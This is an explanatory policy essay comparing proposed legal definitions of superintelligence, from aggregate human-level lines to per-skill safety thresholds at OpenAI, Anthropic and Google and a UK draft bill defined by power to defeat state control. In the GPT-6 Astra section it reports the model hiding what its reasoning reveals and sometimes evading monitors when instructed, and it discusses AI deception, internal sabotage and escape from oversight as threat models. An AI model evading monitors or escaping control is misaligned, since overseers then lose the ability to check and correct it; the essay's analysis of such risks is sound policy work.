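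The better argument for an aggregate line is that nobody can list every dangerous skill in advance. A system that was only average at planning, persuasion, programming and managing money could combine them in ways that a test of any single skill would miss, just as a competent person can run a fraud without being the best at any part of it. A line at human level is also easier to test than one far above it. Testers can recruit people at the relevant level and compare their results with the system's, whereas judging whether an answer is far better than any human's may require expertise that nobody has.

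The sponsors also say they are holding companies to their own promises. Sanders' office quotes Meta's promise to "stop development" and OpenAI's to "halt further development" if their systems went beyond what the companies could operate safely. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023 to pause if its technology outpaced its safeguards. But these promises depend on the companies' safeguards and do not mention human parity, so a company with excellent safeguards could build a system that the proposed law prohibits without breaking its promises.

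Several employees at leading AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke for himself, said the most likely outcome of the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity" and called a ban on superintelligence development "a positive change for the foreseeable future". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". In these statements, both support banning superintelligence, but neither mentions the level at which the ban should begin.

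### Whether the bill would ban AI already on sale

Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues that the introduced bill covers existing systems. It mainly criticizes the bill's list of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", defined by the sponsors as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits, and companies could not use one internally. The traits include the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, get around restrictions to hack into computers, help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans, and modify the system's own functions.

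Reason points out that the sponsors attribute some of these traits to existing AI. When they introduced the bill, they said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". If they are right, the bill would outlaw systems that leading companies already run.

A defense lawyer could answer that "automate" means doing the whole research process without people, but it would be much harder to argue that AI doesn't "greatly accelerate" research. Reason cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that the use of AI in research caused most of the speedup. If so, AI raised the pace by more than 50 percent, which many judges would call a great acceleration. Deception is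 even easier to show, since almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie, and Scher and colleagues report that current systems already lie to users.

The general definition of superintelligence is less likely to cover products already on sale, but that depends on the wording. If Genewein and colleagues are still right that models do not match the median human across most cognitive tasks, existing models might meet a definition that uses "match" and "a broad range", but not one that uses "beats" and "most". The general definition that Stan reports would therefore leave them legal, but the list of traits would not. Reason's headline is right about the bill as a whole. That is because of the list, which doesn't depend on comparisons with people.

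The criminal provisions make uncertain wording riskier for developers. Reason reports that the penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about, and after the sponsors' statements, executives at leading laboratories could not easily claim they didn't know a model might have a listed trait.

Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he praises the technology's potential for "medical breakthroughs". He is right about the pause, which has a floor of 10^25 operations, but this does not answer the objection about the listed traits. A better reply, found in the summary, is that the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as unauthorized hacking, and reserve destruction for superintelligence itself, so the owner of an existing model might be able to bring it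 within the law. That would be difficult for a trait like accelerating AI research, because AI researchers and other customers use models for much the same programming skill.

The sponsors also intend the bill to affect today's industry. Sanders says he wants to pause "the development of increasingly powerful AI" immediately because companies already admit they are losing control. Some AI safety advocates also think the bill goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but declined to endorse the ban, saying that "a more measured approach is necessary".

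In November 2026 Casar told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI, would be a priority in the next Congress and might attract Republicans. Asked how such a ban would work, he referred to the September bill, where the term appears once and is not defined. The closest rule in that bill covers automating or accelerating AI research. A bill built on that rule could avoid comparing AI with humans, but its drafters would have to decide how much help from AI in building the next model is too much.

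## Position three: a separate threshold for each dangerous skill, measured against experts

The companies that build frontier models have faced a version of that question since 2023, about AI research and other skills. Each company picks out skills that could lead to a catastrophe, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a power grid, and sets a separate, per-domain threshold for each. These thresholds don't depend on overall intelligence. A model can cross the one for hacking even if it is mediocre at everything else, and a model that is better than most people at law, accounting and poetry may not cross any.

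These thresholds appear in safety frameworks, the policies in which developers state which capability levels trigger which safeguards. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a framework, four more joined later, and twelve had published one by December 2025. Three of those frameworks, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, cover most of the strongest models.

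### What counts as crossing a line

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for each skill. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High level could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and one at the Critical level could open new ones. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists, for each threshold, what Anthropic plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels" and, since April, some lower "tracked" levels that bring lighter scrutiny.

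| Skill | Framework and level | A model crosses the line if it | Human yardstick | What crossing triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | OpenAI, High | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Novice with help | Security controls; misuse safeguards before release |
| | OpenAI, Critical | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering itself | Expert with help, or none | Safeguards during development as well |
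| | Anthropic, known weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Novice with help | Filters on use, vetting of trusted users, security for the model's weights |
| | Anthropic, novel weapons | Replaces the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | World-leading specialist | The same protections over more uses; advice to policymakers |
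| | Google | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Weak actor with help | Tighter security; a safety case before release |
| Hacking | OpenAI, High | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them | None | Security controls; safeguards against misuse |
| | OpenAI, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | None | Safeguards during development as well |
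| | Anthropic | (No threshold) | | |
| | Google | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | Attacker of unstated skill, with help | Tighter security; a safety case before release |
| AI research | OpenAI, High | Helps as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Mid-career engineer | Security controls |
| | OpenAI, Critical | Fully automates AI research | Superhuman researcher, or the pace of progress | Safeguards during development as well |
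| | Anthropic | Could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress | The whole research staff, or none | Security research, logs of all critical AI development, tests of the model's aims, outside review |
| | Google, acceleration | Has sped up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | None | Much tighter security; a safety case |
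| | Google, automation | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Team | The tightest security in the framework; a safety case |

A threshold based on novices compares what a person can do with the model to what the same person can do without it. Specialists call the difference uplift. It depends on what tools the person already had, so each company fixes a baseline. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best AI models of 2023, and Google uses a world without generative AI. If each model were instead compared with the one before it, a series of small gains could bring a novice to a working weapon without any model crossing the threshold.

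Anthropic's two biology thresholds are set at very different levels of human expertise. The lower one concerns people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. The upper one concerns a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs but lacks one of the few people in the world, perhaps hundreds, who know how to design a new biological agent. A model crosses the upper threshold if it can substitute for that person. It would then be at or near top-human level in that field, and it would still cross the threshold if it were very bad at arithmetic.

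OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking depends on what a model can do "without human intervention", not on a comparison with human experts. It therefore includes autonomy, which Aguirre treats as a separate property, in the skill itself. For AI research, the companies either compare a model with a team or a whole staff, or measure the speed of the field. In Anthropic's example of a doubled pace, if more computing power and better algorithms together multiply the effective scale of training by nine in a normal year, they would multiply it by 81 in a year at double pace. Google's acceleration threshold applies only once a model "has been used" to speed up progress, so the company would learn that it had crossed the threshold after the faster progress had started. That suits a policy on security controls better than a ban.

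An agent that programs like a typical professional engineer and is average at everything else was hard to classify under the earlier definitions, but separate thresholds make it easier. The agent's ordinary knowledge of biology is irrelevant. Its programming might reach OpenAI's High threshold for AI research, if a typical engineer is close enough to a "highly performant" one, and nobody has to decide whether programming is a broad range of tasks.

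### How OpenAI turns expert scores into a verdict

The thresholds are written in prose, so testers need scores to represent them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the company's flagship model in September, gives an example from biology. OpenAI thinks the main obstacle for novices is a lack of practical laboratory skill, especially in fixing experiments that go wrong. It therefore gives the model four tests of that skill and bases each reference score on how human experts perform.

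| Test | Experts who set the score | Reference score | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 36 virologists | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 19 PhD scientists | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | Most common expert answer | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 12 PhD scientists | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

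Three of the reference scores are set at the experts' 80th percentile, so about a fifth of the experts scored higher. OpenAI counts Astra's refusals as correct answers because its safety training makes it decline some questions that it could probably answer. With refusals counted this way, Astra passed three of the four reference scores, and OpenAI treats it as High.

The threshold is about novices, but every test compares the model with experts. OpenAI assumes that if a model troubleshoots better than most specialists, a novice who consults it has something like a specialist at hand. That is plausible, but a novice might still ask the wrong questions or ruin the sample. OpenAI acknowledges the gap, saying that studies of people working in real laboratories could change its conclusion. The reference scores are also less precise than their decimals suggest, because in a group of twelve scientists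 the 80th percentile depends on the scores of two or three of them.

At the Critical level for biology, the comparison shifts from expert performance to expert opinion. OpenAI now has four tests in which a model predicts unpublished laboratory results, such as which bat coronaviruses can enter the cells of which mammals. It chose the reference scores partly by surveying fourteen outside experts, and it acknowledges that setting one "is difficult" for three of the tests. Astra scored below the reference on all four. In predicting how well variants of a virus shell will package, it scored 0.528, nearly the same as its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, against a reference of 0.600.

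To test AI research skill, OpenAI used 41 bugs from its own experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 78% of them, which OpenAI says is below its reference score for High. It is unclear whether scores like these can support such classifications, and this problem affects every capability line.

### "Expert-level assistance" in law

Several legislatures have written the same idea into law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by evading the control of its developer or user, or by acting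 without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

The act does not define "expert-level". A court could read it as the help a typical chemist would give, or as the help of someone who has built weapons. The exception for information available elsewhere in much the same form narrows the phrase somewhat, since a textbook answer doesn't count however expert it sounds. Only the clause on weapons compares the model's help with a human's. The clause on cyberattacks, like OpenAI's Critical threshold, depends on whether a human is involved.

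Crossing this threshold has few direct consequences. The act's main duties fall on companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Such a company must publish and follow a safety framework with capability thresholds that it sets itself, and California can fine it up to $1 million for a violation. The company may change the framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. OpenAI (2026) responded in May with a separate document that applies parts of its Preparedness Framework to the California act and to European rules.

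The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than the final law and did not mention experts. It forbade developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of harm to at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or crimes that a model commits without meaningful human intervention. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. The amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's definition and relies on published frameworks and incident reports instead of a ban on deployment.

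The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, does not measure models against experts either. For weapons and hacking, the test is whether a model significantly lowers "the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or increases the damage they could do, which resembles the companies' novice tests. Each signatory sets its own capability tiers, as in California. The tiers for each risk must be measurable and include at least one that the signatory's model has not reached. A signatory may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable.

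Members of the US Congress have proposed taking more of that judgment away from developers. The news site Transformer, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), compares three proposals, none of them yet law, under which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would evaluate models and the government could block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers of advanced models to get approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and could limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of it would not take effect for 18 months. The power to block is the important change for a per-domain threshold, because the government could stop a model it judged to have crossed a line even if the company disagreed.

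### How OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra

Astra is the fullest example so far of a company applying its highest threshold to its own product. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical for hacking if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and develop working "zero-day" exploits (attacks on flaws the software's makers don't know about) "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human involved. The second is that it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

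In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. By September 1, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), it had decided that Astra met the threshold.

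The first of OpenAI's three kinds of evidence came from automated tests. On ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser into working attacks, Astra scored 100%. OpenAI discounts that result because Astra may have seen the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built a version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

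For the second kind, OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system and told it to break in. The experts could stop the model for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra used up to 64 copies of itself and had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this build lacked some protections in the public release, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to that release. It broke the operating system's defenses within 12 hours.

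The outside evidence is less clear. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra on 226 challenges in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra also found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and a widely used cloud database. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

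Read strictly, the definition requires more than this. One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, and Irregular's results are evidence against meeting the "hardened" requirement. OpenAI's summary of its finding is also softer than its definition, since it refers to "well-protected" systems and to what Astra can do "with the right tools and access". To its credit, the company seems to have applied the classification despite the doubt, which delayed a major product. But a prosecutor who had to prove the same classification beyond reasonable doubt would struggle to establish "many".

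The classification slowed Astra but did not stop it. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra had no part, was one reason for both delays. The new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. The large run resumed on August 28, and OpenAI released Astra to the public on September 3, less than four weeks after the company's first warning.

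The public version of Astra came with several safeguards. In tests with prompts that try to trick a model into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A second system monitors Astra's reasoning and actions and can halt a task. OpenAI reserves the most advanced hacking help for vetted security professionals. Under the settings for those customers, Astra completed 92% of requests to demonstrate that a flaw is exploitable, compared with 2.4% under the default settings. The safeguards restrict access to the skill without removing it from the model.

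OpenAI itself reports weaknesses in some of those safeguards. Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what its written reasoning reveals, and it sometimes evaded the company's monitors when testers instructed it to. OpenAI also found it much less inclined to break rules on its own initiative, so the evasions are more a reason to worry about later models than proof that this one is out of control.

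### Why draw lines this way

Each threshold has a stated reason. Google, for example, identifies the main routes by which a model could cause a disaster and sets the threshold at the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow one of them. An inspector applying such a threshold knows what to look for and can hire professionals to test for it. Testing whether a model can break into a browser is hard, but security companies routinely do this kind of work, and the attack either works or it doesn't. No comparable procedure exists for deciding whether a system matches humans across a broad range of domains.

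Per-domain thresholds also suit existing models, whose abilities are uneven. A threshold for hacking alone could cover Anthropic's Mythos, which a ban on superintelligence would not. A developer might avoid a threshold that requires expertise in most fields by making its model worse at tasks unrelated to the dangerous skill, but this would not avoid a per-domain threshold.

### Skills nobody listed and lines that move

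A list of dangerous skills protects only against the skills on it, and the lists differ. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a February report from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, stated that every member's framework treated advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Anthropic belongs to the forum, yet its July policy has no threshold for hacking. Anthropic restricted Mythos anyway, but nothing in the policy's table of thresholds would have required it to.

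OpenAI's first framework had a Critical level of persuasion for models that could "convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief against their own interests. In April 2025 the company dropped persuasion from the framework, arguing that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called that reasoning unpersuasive. Google has a threshold for harmful manipulation but labels it exploratory. The companies disagree about whether manipulation belongs on the list, so they can't all be right. A better argument for a single threshold at human level is that none of the lists deals well with danger that comes from combining ordinary skills.

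Those who set the thresholds can also rewrite them, and they have often done so when models came close. In 2024 Anthropic turned its threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own into a "checkpoint" that only prompts further tests. It explained that the ability, at the level it had first chosen, would not call for the stronger safeguards. Anthropic has changed its thresholds for AI research more. Until early 2026 the lower of the two was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. On February 10 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold but that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later a new policy replaced the threshold. The present one is met by a model that could replace the entire research staff or by a doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic has reworded it twice since, conceding that it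 "has proven difficult to operationalize".

That history looks bad, but not every change loosened the rules. Anthropic moved part of its old concern, that a model might sabotage the company's work from within, to a new threshold that a model with only "moderate" independence can cross. Google's April revision was stricter. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the update as adding the earlier "tracked" levels and raising the security standard for misuse risks. Any regulator would also revise thresholds as evidence came in, but it would not lose sales when a product crossed one.

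Axios reported in August that OpenAI, too, was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds, most of which date from 2023. There is also a dispute about who applies the thresholds. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI insists that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

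### Anthropic's changed commitment to pause

For anyone who wants a prohibition, the main problem is that when a model crosses a threshold, the company adds safeguards and carries on. For a while, Anthropic came closest to promising something stricter. Its earlier policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would have to stop, whatever its competitors did.

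Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, ended that unconditional promise. Anthropic's reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one pauses while others continue with weaker protections, those others set the pace, and the one that paused loses the chance to do safety research on the best models. The company therefore lists what it will do whatever others do, and separately lists what it thinks every developer should do but says it "cannot commit" to alone.

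Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained catastrophic risk, in which case Anthropic will match them before going on. If Anthropic and a rival with poor safeguards both reach that level, neither promise applies, because Anthropic has no lead and its competitor is not safe. People who want a ban worry most about this kind of race. "Highly capable" also means past the line for automated AI research, so a model that crossed only a biology line would not trigger either promise. Anthropic adds that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit and would strongly consider doing so.

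Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now think no laboratory's promises are worth anything. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call version 3 the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic's argument about competitors is reasonable, and Google similarly says of its own framework that some protections do little good unless the whole industry adopts them. Google may also judge a release acceptable partly because rival models with the same dangerous skill have weaker protections. If both companies are right, the competition that makes voluntary thresholds necessary also leads companies to weaken them.

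Anthropic concludes that it would probably be best for outside bodies to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and whether the arguments are good enough. A legislature could go further by attaching a ban to the companies' definitions. The public would lose more from a ban on some skills than on others. Very few people have a legitimate need for help in designing a new pathogen, so a ban at the upper biology lines would take little from the public. A ban at OpenAI's Critical line for hacking would have kept Astra off the market, and the people who repair the flaws it finds would have lost its help.

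## Position four: define the line by the power to defeat human control

OpenAI's Critical level for hacking describes what a model could do by itself, without comparing it with people. Some legislators and campaigners would write a whole prohibition this way. They think comparison with humans measures the wrong thing, because a machine could surpass every living mathematician and people could still switch it off. They fear a machine that nobody could stop, so they want the law to name that power.

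The fullest attempt to draw the line this way is a British bill that Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced in the House of Commons on September 8, 2026. ControlAI, the campaign group that Miotti runs, wrote it with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Sobel had already argued in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) that pursuing superintelligence should be illegal.

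### The definition in the UK bill

The group's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a superintelligence as an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom". The damage must be possible because the system can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain authorities (the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police) as they do their jobs.

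This definition does not mention intelligence, breadth or human performance. A system could qualify even if hacking were its only skill, and writing better novels and proofs than anyone might not be enough. The agent that programs like a professional engineer and is average at everything else would almost certainly fall outside the definition, however a court defined "expert" or "a broad range".

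The five verbs differ greatly in strength. Neutralizing the army would amount to a coup, whereas ordinary burglars circumvent the police. Because "or" joins the verbs, circumventing is enough, and the main thing excluding lesser systems is the requirement of "serious damage", which the draft does not define. If a model could do to British systems what Mythos reportedly did to classified American ones, a prosecutor could argue that it can get around the intelligence services and seriously damage national security. On that argument, the model would legally be a superintelligence even if people were still better than it at plenty of work.

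Sobel clearly has something larger in mind. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* quotes a speech in which he described a "rogue power stationed inside our data centres" that could seize critical infrastructure. But the definition does not require a system to act by itself, so a model that helped human terrorists escape the police might also count.

The draft appears to match the bill as introduced on the points that outside accounts cover. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quotes a nearly identical definition, with "capability" in place of "capabilities", and reports the same duty on the government to seek a global ban. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, quotes the same prohibition on developing, deploying and operating superintelligence. Parliament lists the bill as the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, without the word "Security".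 Neither account quotes the detailed rules on precursors, so the wording of those rules is ControlAI's, and Sobel's version may differ.

### Skills and research that count as precursors

Police could not enforce a law against a machine that had already defeated them. The draft therefore covers the precursors of such a machine: computing power, certain skills, and research that would bring it closer.

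It names four skills:

- **Hacking** is the ability to break into computer systems and networks.
- **Financial resource acquisition** is the ability to obtain or control enough money, credit or income to buy infrastructure, services or staff.
- **High-risk technology development** is the ability to design, make or procure dangerous technology. The examples run from nuclear and biological weapons to "vehicles" capable of causing physical harm, a description that fits any car.
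- **Human manipulation** is the ability to persuade or deceive people into actions that foreseeably cause serious harm. It counts only if the kind of action does not materially limit it, so a system that could talk people into one particular folly would not qualify.

A system must be able to exercise the skill "independently". It still acts independently if people only approve its decisions as a formality, supply it with resources or carry out its instructions. For example, a system that hired a courier to deliver a package would be acting independently.

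Developers' own thresholds cover some of the same skills, but they set how good a model must be before safeguards apply. ControlAI's draft sets no such level. Its trigger is a "material improvement" in the skill, judged by whether a person with expertise in evaluating AI would consider it "a meaningful increase in the AI system's capacity", given the evidence reasonably available at the time. The Home Secretary could issue benchmarks and thresholds, but they would be evidence of an improvement, not conclusive proof.

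The test is easy to apply to large jumps. GPT-6 Astra solved more than twice as many of Irregular's hacking challenges as its predecessor, and an evaluator would be unlikely to call that trivial. Small steps are harder to judge because the draft does not fix a starting point for the comparison. A developer could release ten slightly better versions, each arguably immaterial, and end up with a model that is much better at hacking. The companies' fixed baselines avoid this problem.

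The draft also defines "material" only for the section on precautions, although the criminal offences use the same word. A court would probably apply that definition to the offences, but a defendant facing a long sentence would have reason to contest it.

An individual who develops a superintelligence, or facilitates its development, faces up to life in prison. A company faces a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court must normally order the model's weights destroyed. The law applies to people in two ways.

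Work designed to produce a material improvement in any of the four skills counts as facilitating superintelligence, and a defendant cannot argue that the work was meant to do good. A security firm that trained a model to find flaws so that hospitals could fix them would seem to be covered.

The other is recklessness, which the draft makes easier to prove in two ways. First, if someone's activities led to a material improvement in a listed skill, the court presumes that there was a substantial risk of developing superintelligence. The prosecutor must still show that the person ignored the risk or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same expertise would not have. Second, if the person broke the government's required precautions and the breach is materially connected to the risk, the breach establishes recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary. A laboratory that followed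 every precaution and was surprised by a jump in hacking ability could therefore mount a reasonable defense, but one that skipped a required filter on its training data would have a much harder time defending itself.

The draft treats automated AI research more strictly, calling it an "accelerant" and banning it outright, with the same penalties. The ban covers AI systems that carry out a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy", meaning that the system shapes the goals, designs or methods without a person specifying or approving them before each important stage. An agent that chose its own experiments and ran them overnight would break the law unless a researcher had approved them first.

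Casar's proposed bill against recursive self-improvement faces the problem of how much help from AI is too much. ControlAI's draft gives one answer, which is that people may use as much as they like if they stay in charge of each stage. But a researcher who approved forty proposals in quick succession might satisfy the wording without controlling anything. The ban also makes no exception for safety research, so it would outlaw agents that devised their own methods for making AI safer.

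### Two other definitions by power

Under the summary of Sanders and Casar's US bill, a system would be illegal if it met either the human-level definition or a second one, which covers systems able to plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity", for example by "overthrowing or undermining" the US government. Read naturally, the second definition sets a much higher threshold than the British one, since a machine could cripple one country's police and spies without disempowering the rest of humanity. But if a court treated undermining the US government as itself a way of disempowering humanity, a system that ran effective disinformation campaigns might qualify.

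The second definition adds little if a court reads the first broadly, because a machine able to disempower humanity would very probably match people at a broad range of tasks. It matters more if the first covers only systems that beat people in most domains, as Stan's account of the introduced US bill suggests. The second definition would then cover a system that was overwhelmingly good at hacking and strategy but poor at everything else.

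A cross-party group of MPs tabled Sobel's earlier proposal, an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, in March 2026. The clause, *Last-resort powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (UK Parliament, 2026), would allow ministers to gain powers to shut down data centers, or AI systems running in them, during an emergency. An emergency exists when a minister has reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system has caused or contributed to a breach of important computer networks and that the breach poses a catastrophic risk. The system could have any level of intelligence, and could act by itself or under human direction. ControlAI, which helped draft the amendment, states in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that it defines superintelligence and could be the first law to do so, but the text of the clause does not support that claim.

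The clause mentions superintelligence only at the end, where it lists subjects for a six-monthly report to Parliament. One subject is the development of AI that could escape human oversight, damage national security by itself and "upend international stability", including systems "described as" superintelligent. No power or penalty depends on whether a system is described that way.

| Text | What the system could do | To whom | Must it act alone? | What follows |
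|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's draft of the UK bill | Seriously damage national security by defeating or evading the authorities | Army, government, intelligence services, police | No | Criminal ban |
| Sanders-Casar summary, second definition | Plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | Humanity, including through the US government | Not stated | Permanent ban |
| Kill-switch amendment | Compromise national security, escape oversight and upend international stability | Nobody named | Yes | A subject for regular reports |

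In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel urged the House of Lords to take up the kill-switch clause in the autumn but called it limited. Ministers could use the clause against a dangerous system only while they could still switch the system off.

### Reasons to name the power

Defining superintelligence by power lets a drafter skip choices that the other definitions require: which humans to compare the system with, how many fields count as broad, and how to treat a system that is excellent at law but bad at cooking. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the government told the Lords in January 2026 that both the definition of superintelligence and whether anyone could achieve it were matters of debate. People can agree that a machine should not be able to disable the police without first agreeing on what intelligence is. Developers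 also could not avoid the prohibition by making a model worse at unrelated work.

The definition also stays tied to the harm. Human performance changes when professionals get better tools, and tests become unreliable when models learn the answers, but the event the law is meant to prevent remains the same. The definition fits Sobel's view of the danger too. In his PoliticsHome article, he writes that superintelligence would be "a threat actor in its own right" rather than a weapon a country could wield, and governments already have institutions that judge how much damage an enemy could do.

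Lord Tarassenko, a peer who belongs to no party, prefers to measure AI against human performance. In Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026), he tells the Lords that Google DeepMind's levels of performance offer the best definition of superintelligence. Testers can follow a model's progress from one level to the next on such a scale, which they can't do with ControlAI's definition. The precursor skills are meant to give warning of such progress.

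The two approaches are closer than they look. Sobel explains the danger of superintelligence by describing systems "smarter and more capable than our top safety engineers and national security apparatus". A machine could defeat the state only by outperforming the people and equipment that defend it. The power definition therefore still makes a comparison, but with large organizations instead of individuals and only in a contest over control. This fits the fear of losing control better than a comparison on every cognitive task, but it is much harder to measure.

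### Testing the power, and a line that moves

The closer a system comes to this legal line, the less safely anyone can check whether it has crossed it. Testers can give a model and a group of lawyers the same exam, but they cannot let a model try to overthrow the government. A simulated state is safer but less informative, because its mock police force and computers may have different weaknesses from the real ones. The test can also cause real harm. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter of September 4 to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, raised the July test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. That test harmed a real company even though OpenAI's agents were far from able to defeat a state.

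In practice, inspectors would test the four skills and infer from the results whether a system could defeat human control. Under ControlAI's draft, they could demand access to the system, run their own tests, and forbid the company to watch or to keep the results, which would make it harder to train a model to pass. The inference would still be weak. Skill at hacking and fundraising does not show that a system could combine them against an alert opponent, and a modest score on each would not rule this out.

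Prosecution would also be difficult, because proving that a system could render the intelligence services ineffective would mean explaining how, and so revealing the state's weaknesses to the defendant. Courts can hear secret evidence, but a developer trying to comply beforehand could not see it. Even knowing its model's abilities, the developer would have to guess at the government's defenses.

Those defenses also change. If the police and the army improved their computer security, a system that had counted as a superintelligence might no longer count as one a year later. If they neglected it, a lawful model could become illegal although nobody had altered it. Defenders will presumably use AI themselves, so the line would tend to rise along with the technology it is supposed to restrain. This makes some sense, because a machine is less dangerous to a country that can resist it. But it weakens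 the claim that the definition is fixed, because the ability needed to cause the same harm changes.

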